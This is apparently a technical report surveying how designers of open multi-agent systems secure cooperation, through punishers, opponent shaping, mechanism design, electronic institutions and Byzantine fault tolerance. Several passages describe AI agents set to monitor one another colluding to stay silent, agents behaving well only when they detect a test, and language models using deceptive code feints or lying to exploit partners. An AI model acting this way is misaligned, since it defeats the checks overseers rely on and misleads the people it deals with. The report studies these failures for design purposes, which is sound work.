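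Noise made recognition harder because programs occasionally made the opposite of their intended move. If this happens on one move in ten, a five-move code word gets through intact 59% of the time and a ten-move code word 35% of the time. But a rival that moves at random matches a given five-move code word about once in 32 games, and a ten-move one about once in 1,024. A longer code word lowers e but raises f, and uses up moves that could have earned points. Rogers and colleagues improved the trade-off with error-correcting codes, which communications engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels.

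*Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, the University of Southampton team's own summary, describes agents that "collude, rather than compete". The tournament was an open system, and the Southampton programs were a closed group inside it, with one designer and a common plan. They cooperated well with one another, which left everyone else worse off. Unlike the robot in the warehouse, the leader got its advantage mainly from its own teammates, which gave up their points. The group exploited a rule that ranked its 60 programs separately although one team controlled them all. Limiting each team to one entry would have prevented this, but only if the organisers could tell who owned each program.

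A rival that knew the leader's code word could have posed as the leader and collected 5 points a round from every ordinary member. Rogers and colleagues gave the leader and the members different code words partly to reduce this risk.

Agents that one designer controls can also collude in this way. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that a developer has set to check or report on one another. If two such agents can each tell that the other will keep quiet, they can both do so, which defeats the purpose of the checks. A designer may therefore want to limit what those agents can learn about each other, even while helping other insiders recognise their partners.

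### Language models that read each other's strategies

Most proof-based programs have never been implemented. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs could read their opponents' source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models can instead read an unfamiliar program and judge what it is likely to do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

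Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the programs' descriptive names and comments. Scrambling every name in the code lowered this to 84%. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

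An error rate of 12% to 16% is well below the 47% at which forging becomes worthwhile, and newer models may do better. But nobody had written those programs to fool a reader. An outsider's owner could test many versions of a defecting program on the same model and keep one that the model misjudges.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match consisted of ten games of ten rounds, and after each game both copies saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one. They told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

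The cooperative models lost only a moderate number of points to the other two kinds, and they mostly responded by adding defences to their programs. Only the deceptive models made much use of feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead its reader, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the match went on. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and later relied more on the history of play, often using variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move.

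Cooperation was less secure in a second game, in which players gather coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population playing this game, in which the more successful types spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable.

Glass used short strategy documents in ordinary English instead of programs. One player, the dictator, decides whether to split a sum of money equally with the other or keep it all. The model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the dictator's strategy. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against every strategy, including itself.

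Mirror, a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, came first. When Mirror met itself, both sharing and refusing were consistent with its rule, and the model selected sharing without needing Löb's theorem. The selfish strategy came last because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. The strategy that always shared finished eighth out of nine because four strategies refused to share with it.

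A language model can recognise a strategy described in different words, but it can also misread it. Glass calculates that losing one share hurts a player about as much as giving five. A cooperative outsider therefore has good reason to describe its strategy clearly. The tournament rules banned secret handshakes, so a group could not recognise its members by a code phrase in the way that the Southampton programs recognised each other by their opening moves.

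### Whether the disclosed program is the one that runs

In both sets of experiments, the experimenters ran the game themselves, using the programs or documents the players had disclosed. In an open system, an outside agent often runs on its owner's private computers, so the owner can show the insiders one program and run another.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption. Duclaux and colleagues proved that cooperation can break down without it. Suppose each owner can secretly replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the owner wants. The opponent can respond only to what it sees, so the replacement doesn't change its move. An owner whose program was going to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore gains by substituting one that defects. The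 same is true for the other owner, and if neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, as it would be with no disclosure at all.

The most direct solution is for the system's operator, or somebody else both sides trust, to run the disclosed programs. The outsider's owner then has to hand over the program and allow no changes after it is checked. The program must also contain everything that determines its move. If it downloads instructions from its owner during the game, reading it beforehand reveals little about what it will do.

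Programs built around language models are hard to check even when nobody cheats. The readable code may do little more than send a prompt to the model and carry out the reply, so the decision stays hidden inside the model.

The insiders' designer could test an outsider's behaviour instead of reading its code, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent that can tell a test from a real interaction can behave well in the test and do as it likes afterwards. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a small example, JustBot, which cooperates with any program that would cooperate with FairBot. An outsider can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. JustBot cooperates because it correctly predicts that the outsider would cooperate with FairBot, but the outsider defects against JustBot.

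## Using controlled agents to deter or steer outsiders

Insiders that recognise a defector can refuse to cooperate with it, but they still get -5 each time they meet it. They would do better if its owner had a reason to make it cooperate. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the designer of a partially controlled system use the controlled agents to provide this reason. Some of these agents simply follow the social law. Others, the punishers, follow it until they detect an agent that breaks it, and then make whatever move keeps that agent's payoff lowest.

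Outside designers know about the punishers in advance. If there are enough punishers, an outside agent that breaks the law loses more from punishment than it gains. A designer who wants the highest payoff therefore builds an agent that obeys, and the punishers never have to act.

### How many punishers a law needs

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, the law is to cooperate. An agent that defects against a law-abiding agent gets 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8. A punisher defects in return, so the offender gets -5 instead of 2, a loss of 7. Let p be the number of punishers and c the number of insiders that obey the law but don't punish. Since agents meet at random, breaking the law doesn't pay if 7p > 8c, or

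p/c > 8/7.

Of 100 insiders, at least 54 must therefore be punishers. The number of offenders doesn't affect this ratio, because Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that two offenders who meet gain nothing, as happens when they cooperate. If they defect against each other, each loses 7, which makes breaking the law even less attractive.

Insiders could produce the same 8 defections in 15 meetings by defecting at random, but that would ruin their cooperation with one another. Punishers avoid this by defecting only against known offenders.

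### Finding the harshest punishment

Defecting is the obvious punishment in the prisoner's dilemma. To find the punishment in other two-player games, Brafman and Tennenholtz construct a "projected game" with the same moves, in which the punisher's payoff is the offender's original payoff with its sign reversed. This game is zero-sum (whatever one player gains, the other loses), and the punisher's original payoffs no longer matter. For the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher's new payoffs are as follows.

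| | Offender cooperates | Offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher cooperates** | -2 | -10 |
| **Punisher defects** | 10 | 5 |

The punisher does better by defecting whatever the offender does. The offender wants to keep its loss low, so it defects too. Its loss is then 5, a payoff of -5 in the original game.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the harshest punishment is always the punisher's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of the projected game. While the punisher plays this strategy, the offender cannot get more than its equilibrium payoff. The offender can guarantee itself that payoff by playing its own equilibrium strategy, so no other punishment can leave it with less. If the game has two roles, the designer solves a projected game for each.

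The punishment may have to be random. Suppose an offender can collect tools from either of two stores, and a punisher can block only one. The offender gets 4 if it picks the open store and 0 otherwise. If the punisher always blocks the same store, the offender gets 4 every time, but if the punisher chooses at random, the offender averages only 2.

The number of punishers needed follows from three payoffs. Let b be the most an offender can get from a law-abiding agent, -v the payoff to which a punisher can hold it, and e the payoff from obeying the law. If punishers make up a share s of the agents an offender might meet, the law deters it when

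(1 - s)b - sv < e, or s > (b - e)/(b + v).

In games with different roles, each payoff is an average over the roles. In the prisoner's dilemma, b is 10, v is 5 and e is 2, so s, the share of punishers, must exceed 8/15, or about 53%. A harsher punishment requires fewer punishers. If mutual defection gave each agent -9 instead of -5, the required share would fall to about 42%.

The choice of law also affects how many punishers are needed. Suppose each agent gets 0 from mutual cooperation and the other payoffs stay the same. The combined payoff is then 0 whether both agents cooperate or only one does, so the designer could make either outcome the law. If the law requires both to cooperate, more than two thirds of the agents an offender might meet must be punishers. If it requires the agent in one role to defect and the other to cooperate, just over one third is enough, because the first agent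 gets 10 by obeying and the second gains only 5 by disobeying. However, an agent in the second role loses 10 by obeying, and breaks even only if it holds both roles equally often.

### Missed offences and short visits

Punishers must either see each game or learn its outcome from someone who did. In the warehouse, an empty storage place shows that some robot kept a tool, but not which one. If punishers recognise an offender in only a share d of their meetings with it, and otherwise cooperate, the condition becomes sd > 8/15. If d is 90%, about 59% of insiders must be punishers. The law fails if d is below 53%, even when every insider is a punisher.

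An offender also profits before anyone knows what it has done. This early profit matters a good deal if outsiders leave, but not in Brafman and Tennenholtz's analysis, which assumes that the games go on without limit. With 54 punishers among 100 insiders, a known offender averages 1.9 per meeting, only 0.1 less than a law-abiding agent. If its first offence goes unpunished, it gains 8 and takes another 80 meetings to lose that gain. With 80 punishers, it loses the gain in two more meetings. A designer who expects short visits therefore needs far more punishers than the minimum, and no number of them will deter an outsider that comes for a single meeting.

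In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishers defect against an offender from then on. That gives a known offender no reason to reform, since cooperating with a punisher would lower its payoff from -5 to -10. A temporary punishment would give it a reason to reform, but also reduce the penalty for each offence.

### The cost of carrying out a threat

Punishing a known defector in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't hurt the punisher, because it gets -5 by defecting and -10 by cooperating. In other games the harshest punishment may hurt the punisher badly, since the projected game leaves out the punisher's own payoff. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proposes a milder method. The designer caps the offender's payoff, and the punisher chooses the policy that is best for itself among those that keep the offender under the cap even when the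 offender responds as well as it can.

They tested this in an online game in which a person and a program each drove a car towards opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car that started closer had the right of way. For the 18 players in a control group, the program backed off whenever the player took the bridge out of turn. For another 37 players, it also backed off, but punished them in the next round by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds, which limited their reward to 2 cents. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely, but that would also have stopped the program's own car from finishing.

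About 15% of each group never took the bridge out of turn. Among the rest, most players who faced punishment stopped after a few rounds, while the control players did it many more times. One control player called the program's car "completely submissive". The punishing car also honked when a player took the bridge out of turn and while it was punishing them. Cooper and colleagues report that without the horn, players did not understand why the car was behaving that way. The experiment doesn't separate the horn's effect from the punishment's, although the players' comments point mainly to the punishment.

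The threat to block the bridge deters outsiders only if they believe it, and they might expect a sensible opponent to drive on, since blocking delays both cars. Brafman and Tennenholtz answer that the punishment is hardwired into the controlled agents, and that this is common knowledge among outside designers. Whether a rational agent would carry out the threat is then irrelevant, because the controlled agents' designer can build them to act against their own interest.

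This reply covers the agents but not their designer, who could reprogram them if punishing outsiders led to large losses. An outside designer who expects that may test the threat. The controlled agents' designer therefore has to make the punishment hard to switch off, and will then keep taking losses if a faulty outsider does not stop offending.

Hardwiring does solve one problem with relying on self-interested agents to punish, which is that each would rather leave the punishing to the others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. In that study, language models could contribute to a common pool and pay to sanction one another. According to the summary in Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), contribution rates were 69% to 94% for traditional models but only 27% to 63% for models trained to reason at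 length, which reasoned their way to free-riding.

Telling a language model to punish is a weaker commitment than hardwiring the punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that when agents had the option of costly punishment, Claude agents used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. It also describes a simulation in which agents were told to be highly bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all of them cheated, and those who punished cheating were punished themselves. A designer who wants a reliable threat could have ordinary code decide when to punish and use the model for other tasks.

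### Teaching an outsider that learns

An announced threat works on a designer who calculates which strategy has the best payoff, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the consequences. In their second study, Brafman and Tennenholtz put a controlled agent, the teacher, in a repeated game with a learning outsider, the student. The teacher knows the payoffs and sees every move, while the student initially knows neither the payoffs nor how the teacher behaves. The teacher tries to make the student cooperate as often as possible, regardless of its own payoff.

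In some games, steering the student is trivial because one of the teacher's moves gives the desired action a higher payoff than the alternative, so the teacher can keep playing that move. In others, it is hopeless because even the worst payoff from the undesired action exceeds the best payoff from the desired one. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases. In the version studied, the student gets 10 if both players cooperate, -6 if both defect, 13 if only the student defects, and -13 if only the teacher defects.

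The experiments used two kinds of student. A "blind Q-learner" keeps one estimate of the value of each move. After every round, it updates the estimate for the move it just made, shifting it a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It doesn't see the teacher's moves or remember its own. An ordinary Q-learner sees the teacher's moves as well as its own and keeps separate estimates for each possible outcome of the previous round. It also takes future rewards into account, with each round worth 0.9 times the one before. Both students favour the move with the higher estimate but sometimes try the other. A setting called temperature controls how often they do this.

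| Student | Teacher | How often the student cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Q-learner | Near-optimal policy | Almost always at temperatures of 1 or less |
| Blind Q-learner | Another blind Q-learner | Up to about 80% at low temperatures |
| Blind Q-learner | Tit-for-tat | Disappointing |
| Q-learner | Tit-for-tat | Almost 100% at temperatures above 3 |

The near-optimal policy required a detailed model of the student. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the blind learner's possible estimates into about 40,000 states and computed the teacher's best move in each, which took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. The same calculation for the simplest ordinary Q-learner would have needed about 10¹⁸ states. Tit-for-tat needs no model of the student, because the teacher only copies the student's last move.

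Tit-for-tat works on the ordinary Q-learner but fails on the blind learner, as a short calculation shows. Early on, the student makes each move about half the time, and so does a teacher that copies it. In the current round, the student then averages -1.5 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting. In the next round, the teacher repeats the student's last move, so the student averages 11.5 if it cooperated and -9.5 if it defected. Defecting therefore raises the student's average reward by 5 in the current round but lowers it by 21 in the next. The ordinary Q-learner counts both effects, but the blind learner credits each reward to the move it has just made, so it learns only that defecting brings a higher immediate reward.

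Brafman and Tennenholtz also ran tit-for-tat with other payoffs and weights on the future. Students almost always cooperated less than 20% of the time when a calculation like this one favoured defection, and mostly cooperated more than 65% of the time when it favoured cooperation by a wide margin. Between these cases, the calculation did little to predict how often they cooperated. Students also needed to experiment. At very low temperatures, which make experimenting rare, tit-for-tat did worse as a teacher than a second Q-learner, perhaps because the student rarely tried cooperating and so rarely experienced the reward.

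Teaching can also help where the designer wants good results from both agents. In another of their games, two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds, and each prefers the other to do the hard pushing. A teacher that always pushes gently will get the student to push hard, but this limits the pair to 10,000 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000. The teacher does better to push gently only until the student has learned to push hard, and then push hard too. Two learners without a teacher managed 7,618 hard pushes.

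### Shaping modern learners

Researchers now call this kind of influence opponent shaping. LOLA, an early method published in 2018, trains an agent using a model of how the other agent learns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, but that the method requires too much computation for language models.

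*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) trains a program that teaches its partner to cooperate and learns when to punish it. The program has a cooperative policy and a hostile one. It starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far its results fall short of what a cooperative partner would have given it. When the total passes a threshold, the program turns hostile for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperates again. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points a round, two standard learners ended up with a combined 2, while a standard learner and the switching program reached a combined 5.99. A version of the program that always cooperated got 0.7, while the learner exploiting it got 3.7.

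Punishment was less useful in a game where agents must clean a river for apples to grow. The switching program often zapped its partner, putting it out of action for a few rounds. The pair earned about 16, compared with 18 when the program always cooperated and 14 for two standard learners. These averages varied too much between runs to rank the methods firmly. Morri and colleagues tested only two players at a time, so the program never had to identify which agent to punish.

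Piche and colleagues applied shaping to a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Their training method rewards the model for helping its partner after good recent results of its own, and for harming its partner after bad ones. They then froze the model and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it in a game about dividing coins. The new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. The shaping method isn't fully reliable, since two of eight training runs produced greedy models.

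An outsider can also use shaping on insiders that keep learning while they work. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to influence another that was still learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. They then changed the shaper's payoffs so that it did best under mutual cooperation, and the learner's average rose to 2.86. The same technique can therefore exploit a learner or teach it to cooperate, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

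Freezing the insiders' weights may not be enough to protect them, because a language model can also adapt to the text it receives during an interaction. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that adapted to each opponent within a single game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they pressured each other into cooperating. This cooperation depended on training with varied partners. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that were told from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting against each other.

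### Outsiders that do not respond

Threats and teaching both fail if an outsider's conduct doesn't depend on its payoffs. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which each could contribute to a shared pot. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, while people's declined. The models also didn't hold back in a round they knew to be the last, when doing so could have no later consequences. This suggests that they weren't calculating which choices would earn them the most as the game went on, so a threat of punishment might not change their behaviour either. These models are fairly small and older, but an outside designer could still use one.

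Punishers can limit the damage from an agent like this but not prevent it. A saboteur is worse, because mutual defection harms the insiders, which is what the saboteur wants. The designer may then have to exclude the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists exclusion among the possible sanctions, along with cutting off an agent's tools or communication channels.

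### Steering traffic with part of a fleet

A designer can sometimes influence outsiders without detecting or punishing anyone. On Pigou's two roads, suppose the designer controls a share a of the cars, up to one half, and sends them all by the wide road, which always takes an hour. The selfish drivers all take the narrow road, which now takes 1 - a hours. The average journey is

a + (1 - a)² hours.

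| Share of cars controlled | Insiders' journey (minutes) | Outsiders' journey (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |

By controlling half the cars, the designer achieves the same average travel time as by controlling all of them. The outsiders have no reason to change roads, since theirs is faster. They don't have to believe a threat, or even know that anyone is steering them, for this to work.

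The whole benefit goes to the outsiders. Each insider still takes an hour, as it would if nobody steered the traffic, while each outsider takes half an hour. Under full control, the insiders would have averaged 45 minutes. A transport authority might accept this to reduce total travel time, but a taxi company probably would not. If a company with half the cars minimised its own average time, it would send half its fleet down the narrow road. Its cars would average 52.5 minutes, the other drivers would take 45, and the overall average would be 48.75 instead of 45. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007) analyses this case, in which a firm commits to its routes first and considers only its own traffic.

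For a larger set of parallel roads, the designer can work out the best division of all the traffic and then assign insiders to its slowest roads, leaving the faster ones to outsiders. If delays rise linearly with traffic, this keeps the total travel time within 4/(3 + a) times the lowest possible, where a is the share of traffic the designer controls, according to *Experimental Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*. With half the cars under control, the total is at most about 14% above the minimum, compared with 33% when the designer controls none. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) extends this approach to road networks of any shape, shared by human drivers and autonomous cars. Its guarantee weakens to that for purely human traffic as the autonomous share approaches zero. A small fleet can still help where one road is badly overused.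 In Pigou's example, controlling a tenth of the cars achieves more than a third of the possible reduction in total travel time.

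## Rules that hold whatever strategy an outsider uses

Punishing or steering outsiders requires agents that the designer controls. The operator of an online market may control no agents, but it still sets the protocol. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a protocol to the rules of chess and a strategy to how a player chooses each move. Whoever sets the protocol cannot choose the outsiders' strategies, but can work out how changing the protocol would change which strategies are good.

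Sandholm's survey chapter *Distributed Rational Decision Making* (1999) addresses this task for open systems, where the strategy the designer wants agents to follow must also be the best one for each agent's owner. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) applies the idea to machines from rival manufacturers, who agree on common rules and then program their own agents.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five qualities such rules might have. The rules should waste nothing, give no owner a reason to abandon the recommended strategy, demand little computation, work without a central decision maker, and treat all agents alike. They consider the second quality, which they call stability, especially important in open systems, where newcomers keep arriving with new strategies. These qualities can conflict. In one problem where agents declare how much their goals are worth to them, the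 stricter of two sets of rules was more stable but less efficient.

### Paying contractors to tell the truth

Suppose a buyer needs a job done, and two contractors could do it at costs of 4 and 7. In a closed system, each contractor is programmed to report its true cost, like the bidding nodes in the contract net. The contractor that reports 4 does the job, and the buyer need not pay more than 4.

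If the contractors belong to other people, the result depends on the payment rule. The table shows the cheaper contractor's profit when its rival bids 7 and the lowest bid wins.

| Cheaper contractor's bid | Profit if the buyer pays the winning bid | Profit if the buyer pays the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | -1 | 3 |
| 4 (its true cost) | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 6.9 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 (loses the job) | 0 (loses the job) |

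When the buyer pays the winning bid, a contractor makes no profit by bidding its true cost, so it overstates that cost by as much as it thinks it can and still win. If it wrongly expects its rival to bid 9, it might bid 8.5 and lose to the rival's bid of 8. The job then costs the rival 7 to do, when the contractor could have done it for 4.

When a buyer hires the lowest bidder but pays the second-lowest bid, a contractor's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it does. The contractor wants to win whenever the lowest competing bid is above its own cost, and to lose whenever that bid is below. Bidding its true cost achieves both, whatever the others bid, so neither the contractor nor the buyer needs to know anyone else's strategy. Economists call a strategy like this dominant, and the design of such rules mechanism design.

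The cheaper contractor therefore bids 4 and receives 7. Because the system is open, the buyer pays 3 more than in the closed system, and the extra 3 goes to the contractor. No resources are wasted, since the same contractor does the job at the same cost, so a designer who cares only about total cost is no worse off.

Going back to paying the winner its own bid would not reliably save the buyer the 3. Suppose each contractor knows only that its rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Each then does best to bid halfway between its own cost and 10, provided its rival does the same. The cheaper contractor bids 7, so the buyer pays 7 again.

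More competition helps the buyer. A third contractor with a cost of 5 would bring the price down to 5. With n contractors whose costs follow the same distribution, the average gap between the two lowest costs is 10/(n + 1), or about 3.3 for two contractors and 1 for nine. The buyer can also announce a maximum price. In this case, a maximum of 6 would save the buyer 1 without giving anyone a reason to lie, but it would leave the job undone if the lowest cost were 6.5.

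The argument for honesty considers one contractor at a time. If the two collude, the more expensive one can bid 20 to raise the other's payment, and they can share the proceeds. A single owner bidding under two names can do the same. The buyer might also cheat by inventing a bid of 4.1 after seeing the real ones, to lower the payment. Parkes and Shneidman, in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, point out that mechanism design implicitly leaves the decisions to a central planner, and the contractors have to trust whoever fills that role.

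### Banning designs and promising payments

A protocol can also govern which agents people may bring. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the choice of an agent as a move in a game between owners. In its example, two owners send agents to bargain over a contract. Each chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and owner 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but also shifts bargaining power towards owner 2. Each owner does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and owner 2 also does best to add the tool. With these choices, each owner gets a payoff of 3.90.

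If the platform bans the tool, both owners still choose the cheap model, but owner 1 gets 4.62 and owner 2 gets 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Owner 2 loses slightly, so the ban has to come from someone who controls access to the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that banning legitimate tools can stifle innovation or lead owners to evade the ban.

Promised payments can influence owners while leaving them free to choose. For example, suppose two owners each choose a format for their agents' messages. If both choose free-form language, owner 1 gets 5 and owner 2 gets 3. If both choose a structured format, owner 1 gets 3 and owner 2 gets 5. If the formats differ, each gets -2. The platform promises owner 1 a bonus of 6 if owner 1 chooses free-form language and owner 2 doesn't. Free-form language is then better for owner 1 whatever owner 2 does, yielding 5 instead of -2 if owner 2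 also chooses it and 4 instead of 3 if owner 2 doesn't. Owner 2 can work this out and chooses free-form language too, so the platform never pays the bonus.

That last step assumes that owner 2 reasons correctly and wants the higher payoff. If owner 2's agent is faulty and uses the structured format anyway, the platform has to pay 6 and the agents still can't communicate. The platform also has to be able to make payments. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is plausible where the platform already charges for computing or access, but not in open-source or decentralised systems with no central authority.

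### Blocking forbidden moves

The auction for the job has rules, such as a deadline for bids. An outsider might bid late, after learning what the others bid, or try to withdraw after winning. A social law would forbid both and rely on outsiders to obey. An electronic institution is a system whose software makes such forbidden moves impossible.

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built AMELI, general-purpose software for running such institutions. Anyone may write an agent, in any programming language, and Esteva and colleagues do not assume that it will follow the rules. Agents interact only by sending messages through AMELI, which filters out any that the rules do not allow at that point.

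Their example is a market in which traders first gather in a virtual meeting room. When enough of them want to trade the same commodity, a manager opens a trading room, where buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers. The designer specifies each activity as a graph whose nodes are stages and whose arrows are the messages that lead from one stage to the next. An arrow can carry conditions, such as a rule that buyers may accept only the lowest offer once all the bids and offers are in. AMELI also controls when agents may enter or leave an activity and how many may play each role, and it keeps a list of obligations agents have taken on.

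This kind of enforcement works regardless of the outsider's payoffs, memory or intelligence. If a buyer tries to accept a more expensive offer, the acceptance message has no effect. Nobody has to detect an offence afterwards, so the rule also holds for an outsider that visits only once, which punishers could not deter.

The software can block only what it can recognise as forbidden. A seller may describe broken goods as new in a valid message, just as a node in the contract net could list sensors it doesn't have. In AMELI, an obligation is a duty to send a certain message in a certain activity, so the software can record that a seller still has to confirm a delivery, but it cannot check what is in the parcel. The same limit applies when language-model agents share files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an enforced access rule can keep one agent from overwriting another's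 work, but protects only the operations it covers.

An intermediary can do somewhat better by predicting the consequences of actions. *Tackling Challenges of Robustness Measures for Autonomous Agent Collaboration*, by Jin, Kannengießer and colleagues, reviews proposals for open systems, including one in which agents must ask permission before they act. The system simulates the possible results and refuses any action that would leave the group in an insecure state. This can stop a harmful combination of individually harmless moves. But the simulation is only as accurate as its model of the world, which may depend on what the agents have reported.

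Poor work is a particular problem for the auction. Suppose a third contractor would do a worthless job at a cost of 2. It bids 2, wins, and receives the second-lowest bid, which is now 4. The contractor has bid its true cost, but the rule that makes truthful bidding the best strategy has selected the contractor who does the worst work.

The buyer therefore has to inspect the work. If it detects a worthless job with probability d and then refuses to pay, the third contractor's expected payoff is 4(1 - d) - 2, which is negative only if d exceeds one half. The protocol can include the inspection, but somebody still has to judge the work.

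### Outsiders that are faulty or malicious

Payments and inspections influence owners who want the money. A malicious contractor might bid 0 to stop the job from being done, and a faulty one might bid 0 by accident. The other contractors would still do best to bid their true costs, as they would whatever anyone else bid, but the buyer would not get its job done.

The intermediary may also be faulty or malicious. Participants can avoid relying on a single operator by running copies of the intermediary on several computers. These copies must agree on which messages arrived and in what order, even if some of the computers fail or belong to an attacker. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different recipients.

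The term "Byzantine fault" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the problem, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors.

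Three generals cannot survive even one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing as each other, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. Lecture notes from Imperial College London compare two cases in which lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat:

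- Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and is lying. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 that heard "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

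Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order it heard, then follows the majority of the three orders it now has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

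The result for three generals extends to larger groups. Suppose some method allowed 3f participants to survive f traitors. Three generals could then each simulate f participants, and the method would let them survive one traitor, which is impossible.

If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. This assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so that a missing one is noticeable. If delays may last for an unknown period, the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

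A group that decides by voting needs at least four participants to tolerate one Byzantine participant. As many as f participants may never reply, so a group of n cannot wait for more than n - f votes. With three participants and one fault, two votes have to be enough. A Byzantine participant can then vote for one decision with the first honest participant and for another with the second, so that both pass. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the bound to this splitting of honest participants into two groups. With four participants, a decision needs three votes. Any two sets of three voters share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and won't vote for both decisions, so only one decision can pass.

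*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a classical proof that no deterministic method can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant might crash. Practical systems therefore assume that delays eventually stay within some limit.

These bounds are hard for an open system to meet. If every insider works correctly but any outsider may be Byzantine, the designer needs at least 2f + 1 insiders for f outsiders, so ten outsiders require at least 21 insiders. The designer also has to know how large f can get, which is difficult if one party can join under many names. A simpler choice is to give outsiders no vote and run all copies of the intermediary on the designer's own machines, but outsiders then have to trust the designer.

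### Separating selfish from Byzantine participants

According to Parkes, computer science has usually treated agents as cooperative and sometimes adversarial, while economics has treated them as self-interested. Neither description fits a system that has all three kinds. In 2005 Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues combined them in the BAR model, named after its Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants.

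| Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Byzantine | May do anything, for any reason |
| Altruistic | Follows the protocol even when breaking it would pay |
| Rational | Follows the protocol only if that serves its own interest |

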